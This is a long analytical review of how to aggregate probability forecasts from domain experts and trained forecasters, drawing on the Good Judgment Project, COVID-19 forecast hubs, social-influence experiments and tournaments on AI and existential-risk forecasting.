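| Trained teams against untrained teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
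| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The project's training was meant to reduce bias, but more than 80% of its benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people learned to translate phrases such as "very likely" into numbers more consistently. Superforecasters also had less bias and more information than ordinary trained teams, but lower noise still accounted for about half of their advantage.

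Averaging reduces noise, as training does, so training probably improves a large pool less than it improves a single person. Neither averaging nor training gives people facts they lack, but domain experts might. The tournament data cannot show how much experts would add, because the model compared volunteers with other volunteers.

"Noise" in this model means any variation unrelated to the outcome, so averaging does not always cancel it out. If everyone believes the same false rumour, their average will contain the same mistake. The researchers also acknowledge that the noise term could absorb systematic effects that their model leaves out.

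*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used the model to compare ways of combining the tournament forecasts. For untrained individuals, a plain average improved the Brier score by about 0.05. Averaging reduced noise, which improved the score by 0.07, but it also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by 0.02.

A probit average avoided most of that loss. It converts each probability into a position on a normal curve, averages the positions, and converts the result back. The plain average of 60% and 99% is 79.5%, while the probit average is 90%. But two forecasts of 70% still average 70%, even when they rest on independent evidence that together can justify more confidence.

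For superforecasters, a plain average did as well as methods that used past results, except shortly before questions resolved. The researchers infer that most of the superforecasters' disagreement was noise and that they had little private information left to combine. A more complex method, designed to combine scattered information, did worse than the probit average when nearly everyone in a crowd came from the same team. The teammates had already shared what they knew, and the method treated some of their remaining noise as information.

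For a mixed panel, this suggests averaging within each group and extremizing only when combining the two. Ten virologists probably know much the same things, so averaging suits them, but virologists and forecasters are more likely to disagree because they have different evidence. The tournament data can't test this because they didn't include a separate panel of domain experts.

### Medians, track records and small crowds

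Organisers often have no past scores for their forecasters. In *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) tested methods that don't need past scores on 36 teams' forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths. A plain average did well for places with many deaths. For other places, the median and some trimmed averages, which drop the most extreme forecasts, were more accurate.

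When past scores exist, an organiser can give more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate. McAndrew and colleagues report that earlier studies of more advanced methods, including performance weights, found only marginal improvements over equal weights. Satopää and colleagues also found little benefit from such weights when they compared aggregators. They used past results to make the probit average more or less extreme and to shift it up or down. Adding weights for past accuracy and frequent updating then brought little further benefit.

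Mannes, Soll and Larrick's 2014 approach ranks people by past accuracy and averages the forecasts of only the best few. This requires less precise records because an organiser only has to identify roughly who is good. But the best few may all be experts or all be trained forecasters, so the average would no longer combine the two groups.

Budescu and Chen (2015) instead score people by how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes without them. Someone with a mediocre record can still contribute if their mistakes differ from everyone else's, so this score fits the argument for a mixed pool better than ranking individuals does. But a person's contribution still depends on the formula used to combine the forecasts. In the example with the more accurate experts, adding the forecasters makes the plain average worse than the experts alone but improves the correct combination.

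Palley and Soll (2019) address the problem that an average can count shared information too heavily. Suppose everyone has seen a model that predicts 90 hospital admissions, and each person also has a private observation. These observations average 110. If people give the model and their own observation equal weight, their estimates average 100, even though many private observations together should outweigh one model. Palley and Soll also ask people to predict the average of everyone else's estimates. Here they would say about 95, because they know that the others have seen the model too. The organiser can infer from the gap between 95 and 100 that shared information is holding the estimates down and that the forecast should be higher.

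### When learned weights beat the median

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many modelling teams, had far more past results than most expert panels. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) used those results in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* to test whether weighting models by past accuracy beat a median that counted every model equally.

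Each week, the researchers scored the models over the previous 12 weeks relative to a simple baseline. A score below 1 was better than the baseline. They kept the best ten models and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−*θ* × score). If *θ* is zero, all ten have equal weight. If *θ* is 4, models with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 get 77% and 23% of their combined weight. The researchers chose *θ* each week to give the best results over the same 12 weeks.

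Ray and colleagues settled on this method in May 2021 and tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. The weighted median beat the unweighted one in nearly every week for deaths, but did worse for cases. They attribute the difference mainly to the models' relative skill being more stable for deaths. A few models consistently predicted deaths well, partly because a rise in cases gives early warning of a rise in deaths. Cases had no comparable warning sign, and the best model changed from one phase of the epidemic to the next.

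In July 2021, for example, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The weights then shifted towards it, but it kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Something similar happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

Limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, although the researchers checked this only after seeing the problem. In Europe, learned weights did worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten best models had forecasts for a given country.

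Which group predicts better may also change over time. Experts might be more accurate early in an outbreak, when few people understand the disease, and trained forecasters might be more accurate later, once there is plenty of data. Weights based on early accuracy would then favour the less accurate group later on.

### Too few questions to learn from

Even if the groups' relative skill is stable, a mixed panel rarely has enough resolved questions to measure it. Suppose that both groups are equally accurate and that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, which shared luck alone can produce on yes-or-no questions. The ideal weight for each group is 50%. If an organiser estimates that weight by regression from *n* past questions, its standard error is approximately

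½ × √((1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)) / √*n*

where *c* is the error correlation. With the 15 questions in the vaccine study, the standard error would be 56 percentage points. More than a third of the time, the estimate would give one group all the weight or more, losing the whole benefit of pooling. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take about 475 questions.

Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy is harder when their records are uneven. Taylor and Taylor had complete forecasts from only two of their 36 teams. In a mixed panel, the trained forecasters may have hundreds of scores on other subjects, while the experts have none. Satopää and colleagues treated volunteers without a record as though they had forecast 50% every time. In a mixed panel, that rule would give every new expert the same weight as someone who knew nothing, regardless of the expert's knowledge of the subject.

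Recent methods for correcting whole probability curves also need past results. A common one is the beta-transformed linear pool, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) applies to dates and quantities. It uses a flexible function to adjust the pooled probability that the answer will fall below each value. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that one version raises probabilities above 50% and lowers those below it, much as extremizing does.

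*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes the method for two sources that predict when something will happen, as a mixed panel does when it forecasts a vaccine's approval date. Even with two sources, the organiser has to estimate three numbers from past data, one for the weights and two for the shape of the curve. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lets the correction change over time. That could help when a panel's confidence drifts, but a changing correction is even harder to estimate from 15 questions. A panel with such a short record would do better to fix equal group weights in advance, and to extremize only if the two groups can show that they used different evidence.

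## Whether seeing each other's forecasts helps more than averaging independent ones

An organiser can have the two groups share what they know before anyone makes a forecast. For example, virologists could tell trained forecasters which trial results to trust, and the forecasters could tell the virologists how often approvals run late.

When domain experts and trained forecasters agree, explaining their evidence to each other can show whether they relied on different evidence, and so should be more confident, or only read the same trial report. Averaging their forecasts cannot show this. But sharing forecasts and evidence can also spread mistakes, and averaging improves accuracy less when everyone makes the same mistakes.

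### What exchange has to achieve

Suppose the worse group's root-mean-square error is 1.2 times the better group's. The table shows average squared errors, scaled so that the better group's error before any exchange is 1.

| | Better group | Worse group | Error correlation | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| After exchange, nobody more accurate | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.8 | 1.09 |
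| After exchange, worse group improves | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| After exchange, both groups improve | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

With independent forecasts, the pool is more accurate than the better group. If exchange raises the error correlation to 0.8 and neither group learns anything, the pool is less accurate than the better group. If only the worse group learns, the pool again beats the better group but is less accurate than the pool of independent forecasts. Even if the worse group fully caught up with the better one, the pool's error would be 0.90. Exchange beats averaging independent forecasts here only if at least one group becomes more accurate than the better group was at the start.

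Many studies instead report whether individuals became more accurate, which is much easier to achieve. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, use the diversity decomposition to show why:

**change in average squared error = change in squared error of the mean + change in spread**

The three people forecasting a vaccine's approval expected it in 8, 11 and 20 months, and it took 12. If they see their mean of 13 and each move halfway towards it, their forecasts become 10.5, 12 and 16.5. Their average squared error falls from 27 to 7.5, but their mean is still 13, so the group forecast is no better than the one the organiser could have got by averaging their independent forecasts.

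Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually became more accurate. In most of the settings studied, individuals usually improved even when the group's mean became less accurate.

The mean moves only if some people have more influence than others. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly replace their estimates with weighted averages of their own and other people's, and

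change in the mean / standard deviation of first estimates = unevenness of influence × correlation between influence and estimate

The unevenness of influence is its standard deviation across people divided by its average. If unevenness is 0.5, and influence has a correlation of 0.3 with giving a high estimate, the mean estimate rises by 0.15 standard deviations of the estimates. That helps if the mean was too low and hurts if it was too high. People can gain influence by being persuasive, having a large audience, or just refusing to change their minds.

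### Showing people each other's numbers

The simplest form of exchange is to show people each other's forecasts without any reasons. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing.

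Seeing other answers made the students more confident and their answers much more alike, but it did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers, so a range around the middle had to include about one more person's answer on each side to contain it.

Influence slightly reduced the average's error, although the paper's title suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the questions they chose. The true answer to the murder question was 198. The geometric mean, which wild guesses affect less, was 174, but a few huge guesses pulled the ordinary mean up to 838. Students who saw an inflated mean like this raised their answers, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. An organiser who averaged the final answers would have lost little accuracy, but might have mistaken the students' agreement for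 certainty.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more favourable result from a larger experiment, which Becker's 2018 doctoral thesis of the same title describes in detail. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. They answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In one kind of network, 40 people each saw the average answer of their neighbours, and everyone had the same number of neighbours.

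In these networks, error fell by 10% for the group's mean, 12% for its median and 23% for individuals. Control groups, who revised without seeing anyone else's answers, did not improve their mean or median significantly, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the gain. Becker also argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

The mean improved because accurate people changed their answers less and so pulled everyone else towards better answers. Accurate people changed less even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's first answer was from the neighbours' average.

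The researchers also built networks in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Overall, these networks did not reliably reduce error. A panel that hears first from its most eminent virologist runs a similar risk, because eminence was a poor guide to accuracy in the workshops on expert status.

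Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed.

### When people look before they forecast

Participants in both experiments had to answer alone first. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) studied forecasting without this step on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes Estimize users as professional analysts, amateurs and students, so they resemble a mixed panel more than a group of students does. When users could see each other's estimates, their consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time.

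Da and Huang tracked which information Estimize users looked at before forecasting. The more public information users viewed, the less weight they gave to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less so. Because users who look at more information may differ from other users, the researchers also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what people could see for randomly selected stocks and users. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and Estimize began hiding other users' estimates in November 2015.

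Seeing each other's forecasts can make people more accurate individually but make their average less accurate, even when each person uses the information sensibly. Suppose three people each have one independent clue, with an average squared error of 1. If they forecast alone, the mean of their forecasts has an error of 0.33. Now suppose they forecast in turn, and each one averages all the clues so far. Their own errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the average individual error falls from 1 to 0.61. But the first clue affects all three forecasts and the last affects only one, so the mean of the forecasts gives the first clue 5.5 times the weight of the last. The error of that mean is 0.46, compared with 0.33 for independent forecasts.

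The order of forecasts can make herding worse. Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd* reports that herding on Estimize had the most impact when influential users forecast early. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that people conformed more when rewarded for their own accuracy, while rewarding them for the group's accuracy made their estimates more varied and the group more accurate.

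### Why people give advice too little weight

Outside settings like Estimize, people often give other people's estimates too little weight. In experiments on advice, they usually give their own estimate more than half the weight, even when the adviser is just as accurate. Yaniv argues that this is because people know the reasons behind their own estimate but see only the adviser's number. Larrick and Soll found that some people also believe averaging two estimates gives only average accuracy. In later work, Soll and Larrick showed that people often split the difference on some questions and keep their own answer on others, rather than weighing the two estimates each time.

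Pilgrim and Becker calculate how much weight an expert should give to a group. If the expert's average squared error is *E* and the group's is *G*, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the group is

*E* / (*E* + *G*)

If an expert's typical error is half the group's, the expert's squared error is a quarter of the group's. The expert should then give the group 20% of the weight, which would reduce the expert's squared error by 20%. Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even experts should always listen a little, because the formula never gives the group zero weight. But this assumes that the errors are independent. If this expert's errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the group's, the best weight on the group is zero.

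People who refuse to average may be trying to pick the better adviser instead. Soll and Larrick explain that picking works when one adviser is much more accurate, the advisers' errors are highly correlated, and people can tell who is better. If the worse adviser's typical error is 1.2 times the better one's and the error correlation is 0.4, averaging is more accurate than always picking the better adviser. If the correlation is 0.8, picking is more accurate for someone who identifies the better adviser more than about 80% of the time. If the worse adviser's error is twice the better one's at the same correlation, being right 65% of the time is enough.

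In a mixed panel, ignoring advice matters most when one group does it more than the other. Suppose the experts say 60% and the forecasters say 20%. After seeing each other's forecasts, the experts move a tenth of the way, to 56%, and the forecasters move halfway, to 40%. The average rises from 40% to 48%, as if the organiser had given the experts' original forecast 70% of the weight. This improves the forecast only if the experts deserve that weight, and confident people aren't always accurate.

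### Exchanging reasons, then forecasting in private

If people ignore advice because they can't see the reasons for it, letting advisers explain their reasoning should help. But in an open discussion, talkative or persuasive people can gain as much influence as the central person in a network. People may also feel pressure to agree in public. Becker describes a 1955 experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed much less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see each other.

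The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without this pressure. People first research the question and answer privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons for them. A facilitator encourages them to share evidence and settle what the question means, but does not ask them to agree on an answer. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

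*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test in which 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated future conditions at the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved the groups' averages as well as individuals' judgments. It also cleared up ambiguous wording, which averaging cannot do. If half a panel thinks a question is about reported cases and the other half thinks it is about infections, the average of their answers is not an estimate of either.

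All eight groups held discussions, however, so some of the improvement may have come from trying twice. Becker makes the same criticism of a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues. Estimates made after discussion were more accurate than those of people who worked alone, but the discussion groups had done the task several times and the individuals only once. In the Good Judgment Project, trained teams beat trained individuals, but the teams and individuals were different people.

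Discussion also can't give a group evidence that none of its members has. The participants who judged COVID-19 preprints followed a similar procedure and still predicted poorly.

### Giving forecasters an expert's model

Experts can also share knowledge by building a model for others to use. In their UK contest, Bosse and colleagues let participants forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths directly, or forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. People who chose the second method saw a model's estimate of this number and could adjust it. Software then simulated the resulting cases and calculated deaths from them using a typical delay and a fixed fatality ratio.

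A person can judge how the end of restrictions will change behaviour, while the software accounts for reporting delays and day-of-the-week effects. The table shows scores for forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to an ensemble of computer models that scored 1. Lower scores are better.

| | Direct forecasts | Reproduction-number forecasts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, raw numbers | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
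| Cases, logarithms | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Deaths, raw numbers | 0.89 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Deaths, logarithms | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

The two methods were comparable on cases, but the reproduction-number forecasts were about twice as bad on deaths. Because different people used the two methods, Bosse and colleagues also compared forecasts that the same person had made both ways. Again, most people did about equally well on cases with either method, and worse on deaths with the reproduction number.

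The interface probably caused much of this. Participants could preview the cases that their reproduction number implied, but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the fatality ratio. The software estimated that ratio from the previous four weeks, while vaccination, the Delta variant and a younger mix of patients were changing it. Anyone who knew this could account for it when forecasting deaths directly, but not when forecasting the reproduction number. The preview also makes the result on cases harder to interpret, because participants may have adjusted the number until the case curve looked right, in effect forecasting cases directly.

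Every reproduction-number forecast of deaths went through the same model and so contained its mistakes. Recruiting more forecasters would not have removed those mistakes. The ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time did so only 46% of the time. Bosse and colleagues suggest letting people see the implied deaths and adjust the fatality ratio. This would complicate the interface but let people correct the model.

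Combining direct forecasts with those made using the model helped when forecasts were scored on a logarithmic scale, even for deaths, but not when they were scored on raw numbers. Direct forecasts outnumbered model-based ones by about two to one, which limited how much the model's errors could worsen the combined median. If everyone had been required to use the model, the organisers would have had no direct forecasts to offset those errors.

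### Comparing the same people before and after

To find out whether exchanging forecasts works better than just averaging them, researchers need to compare the average of people's revised forecasts with the average of the same people's earlier, independent ones. The Zurich experiment, the experiment by Becker and colleagues and the reef study allow this comparison. Da and Huang compared separate sets of forecasts, but random selection makes their comparison a reasonable substitute. The UK contest doesn't allow it, because it compared two ways of forecasting rather than forecasts before and after an exchange.

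None of these studies put domain experts together with trained forecasters, but the vaccine study did. Its participants forecast before and after seeing the consensus, so its data might allow a comparison of the two approaches. The 2022 tournament on existential risks also collected forecasts before and after the two groups exchanged arguments, though their forecasts of the risk from AI did not converge.

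Until such a comparison exists, an organiser can do both by asking everyone for a private forecast before the exchange, which adds one short round. This records each group's knowledge before anyone influential speaks. It also lets the organiser compare the accuracy of the average forecast before and after the exchange, and learn which to use next time.

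## What resolved questions about AI show

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and superforecasters worked on the same questions, first apart and then together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half experts and half superforecasters. The experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks.

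*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions and forecast again.

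Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. The experts remained more pessimistic, above all about long-run threats from AI. The two groups' forecasts therefore did not converge, contrary to what the experiments on social influence would suggest, and pooling them after the debate would still have combined two different views.

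### Accuracy on 38 questions

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results.

Participants' answers were in dollars, tonnes, percentages and dates, so nobody could simply add up the errors. A $3 error in the price of hydrogen might be better or worse than a 0.3-million-tonne error in the amount of captured carbon dioxide. A standardised score avoids this problem by comparing each person's accuracy with how much accuracy varied between people, measured in standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than 84% of participants.

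The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

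A mixed pool should do best when the two groups are about equally accurate. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But the institute's summary compares this median only with individuals and simple algorithms. It doesn't report separate scores for the superforecasters' median and the experts' median, so it doesn't show whether mixing the groups helped.

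Most of that improvement could have come from averaging within one group. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 between two people in the same group and 0.4 between people in different groups, as in the earlier comparison of panels, averaging 80 people from one group would remove about 40% of one person's error variance. Averaging both groups would remove about 50%, so a single group would provide four fifths of the gain. These correlations are only illustrative, and the real ones could make mixing more valuable or worthless.

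The summary also reports no accuracy scores by stage, so readers cannot tell from it whether the merged groups forecast better than the separate ones had. The organisers collected forecasts at each stage, so a researcher with the data could compare them.

The human forecasters did less well against two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules beat individual participants. The joint median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a ministry could extend a trend line at almost no cost, and a panel of either kind would have to beat that line before the choice between panels mattered.

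### Each group led on a different subject

The two groups' overall scores were similar, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. The superforecasters were more accurate on the two climate questions in the institute's summary. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

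The experts were more accurate than the trained forecasters on the four AI questions described. Three asked about scores on standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

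The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The third row is an equally weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, and the fourth extremizes that average by squaring its odds, the correction that suits two groups with independent evidence.

| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY | Olympiad gold | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% | 2.3% | −2.60 |
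| Domain experts | 21.4% | 25.0% | 43.5% | 8.6% | −1.55 |
| Mixed pool | 15.4% | 16.1% | 31.8% | 5.5% | −1.94 |
| Mixed pool, extremized | 3.2% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | −3.55 |

The mixed pool scores better than the average of the two groups' log scores (−2.07), as a linear pool always does when the groups disagree. It scores worse than the experts alone because the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts did on all four questions, so any weight on their forecasts would have lowered the pool's probability. Even a 20% weight would have worsened the experts' score from −1.55 to −1.69.

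Extremizing the pool makes it much worse than either group, because both groups were on the wrong side of 50% every time.

The Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. With each outcome treated as a yes-or-no event, the mean score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The superforecasters' root-mean-square error is therefore 1.18 times the experts'. At that ratio, an equal-weight pool beats the experts alone only if the correlation between the two groups' errors is below 0.67, and an ideally weighted pool does so only if it is below 0.84. The actual correlation is 0.995, and the equal-weight pool scores 0.69.

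A funder who did not know in 2022 which group to trust might still have been glad to pool the two groups' forecasts. The pool's mean log score would have been 0.66 better than the superforecasters' and 0.39 worse than the experts'.

### How much four questions can prove

The experts' apparently large lead comes from four questions that are close to being a single question. The same language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading during the same period, so forecasters would have given all four outcomes high or low probabilities depending on how quickly they expected AI to progress.

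If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the combined outcome about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the questions amount to a single observation, the ratio is about 2.8, roughly the same evidence as one event that one adviser gave a 28% chance and another gave a 10% chance.

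Slower progress would also have reversed the ranking. If none of the four outcomes had happened, the superforecasters' mean log score would have been −0.11 and the experts' −0.30, with the pool again between them at −0.20.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. On all six questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, including cheaper hydrogen, more carbon capture and more capable AI. AI then advanced faster than either group had expected, and climate technology advanced more slowly. Specialists who are optimistic about their own field would produce this pattern even if their knowledge gave them no advantage. We would need AI questions on which progress was disappointing to show that AI experts know something useful and aren't just optimists who happened to be right.

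Pooling looks better when the two subjects are combined. Dividing each group's error on a question by the average of the two groups' errors puts dollars, tonnes and probabilities on one rough scale. On that scale, the mean squared error over the six questions is 1.003 for the superforecasters, 1.051 for the experts and 1.000 for an equal average of the two. The average beats both groups overall because each group led on some questions, though it doesn't beat the better group on any single question.

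The lead is tiny and depends on the choice of scale. A funder who had used experts for AI and superforecasters for climate would have done far better, with a mean squared error of 0.749. But nobody had evidence in 2022 for dividing the subjects that way, and someone who believed that specialists matter most in technical fields might have chosen experts for both.

The institute chose to describe these six questions in its summary, several of them because the results were surprising, so they are not a random sample of the 38. The near-tie across all 38 is better evidence of how the two groups compare in general, though the AI questions are the best evidence here about AI.

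### Who counted as an AI expert

The tournament's experts came from several fields, and some who answered AI questions did not work on AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a forum post comparing the tournament's forecasts with estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines all the experts because few AI specialists had answered the questions it uses. About two thirds of the experts who answered those questions either specialised in AI or studied existential risk in general.

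Those questions were about the money and computing power that go into training large AI models. The table shows the post's figures for spending.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

The experts' forecast of current spending matched Epoch AI's figure, and averaging it with the superforecasters' would have moved it away, to $47.5 million. On growth, both groups' forecasts were far below Epoch AI's range, so no weighted average of the two could have reached it. Epoch AI's figures are themselves estimates, so this comparison doesn't test accuracy. But it resembles the benchmark results, where the experts were closer and both groups' forecasts were too low.

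*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a similar difference across the tournament's questions. AI specialists generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for AI milestones than other participants did. The groups disagreed less about these near-term milestones than about the risks from AI.

### An earlier mixed group

In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put AI questions to a group that *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes as a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 questions that had resolved, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 asked for a date or quantity.

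The mixed group appears to have done well on questions about dates and quantities, with an average log score of 1.766, compared with 0.701 in a later Metaculus tournament on AI progress (higher is better). But the two sets of questions were different, and a log score for a quantity depends heavily on how predictable the quantity is. The group's score also combines forecasters and safety experts, so its success could be due to either.

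In the later tournament, forecasters who were too optimistic about AI were often far too optimistic. When progress fell short of the median forecast, the true value was more likely to be in the bottom tenth of the predicted range than between there and the middle. People forecasting AI sometimes expect too much progress, although the four benchmark questions could suggest that they always expect too little. If experts lean towards fast progress and trained forecasters towards slow progress, pooling their forecasts would work better in a period when progress fell between the two.

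### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a larger, single-year survey in which 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025. Most heard about it through the newsletter or X posts of AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Some also had strong forecasting records, including Peter Wildeford, who is regularly a top forecaster and came 14th in this survey.

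The first five questions asked for the best score any AI model would reach on a benchmark. Starting scores include OpenAI's o3 results where Epoch AI gives them.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
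| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 percentage points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 30. Predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament because many of the questions there were about things that hardly change.

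Respondents predicted MATH and MMLU scores more accurately than the tournament's participants had, but their task was easier because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or more and had just seen a new model improve several of the scores. The survey also had no comparison group of superforecasters, so the result does not show that the respondents' accuracy came from their knowledge of AI.

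The respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Epoch AI attributes this to some people not extending the existing trend, and to others expecting AI companies to avoid publicising high scores on such a test. The second group's knowledge of the industry led them away from the answer a trend line would have given.

The survey suggests how pooling can help with AI forecasts when forecasters disagree about the pace of progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the other half, including on FrontierMath, but the two halves were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. The overall median for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the outcome, so the outcome probably lay between the two halves'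 forecasts. This condition, called bracketing, was missing from the four questions in the 2022 tournament. But the two halves were more and less optimistic followers of AI, rather than experts and forecasters, and both contained people with experience in the field.

Respondents did less well outside the benchmarks. They gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in several areas. Three of these questions resolved, all as "yes":

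- cybersecurity, 60%
- models acting on their own, 65%
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 30%

The mean Brier score of these forecasts is 0.258 on the 0 to 1 scale, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The median forecast overestimated public worry about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

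Someone who knows AI research may have no special knowledge of company revenue or opinion polls, so questions about them may have been outside the respondents' expertise. A financial analyst might have been the domain expert on revenue.

### Biology experts and superforecasters make the same mistake

The 30% forecast for weapons of mass destruction was too low mainly because respondents doubted that AI models could meaningfully help people with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much help AI models could give in a separate study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Its questions included AI performance on a virology test.

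As with the vaccine forecasts of 2020, averaging cannot correct a mistake that both groups make. The biologists presumably knew more about laboratory work and the superforecasters more about base rates, but the answer also depended on how fast AI models were improving, which neither kind of knowledge covers. The panel may have needed people who work on AI more than it needed a better way of averaging the two groups' forecasts.

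### An ongoing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects AI forecasts from experts and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes surveys in which computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and the general public answer the same questions. When the institute launched the panel in November 2025, it said it had recruited 339 experts.

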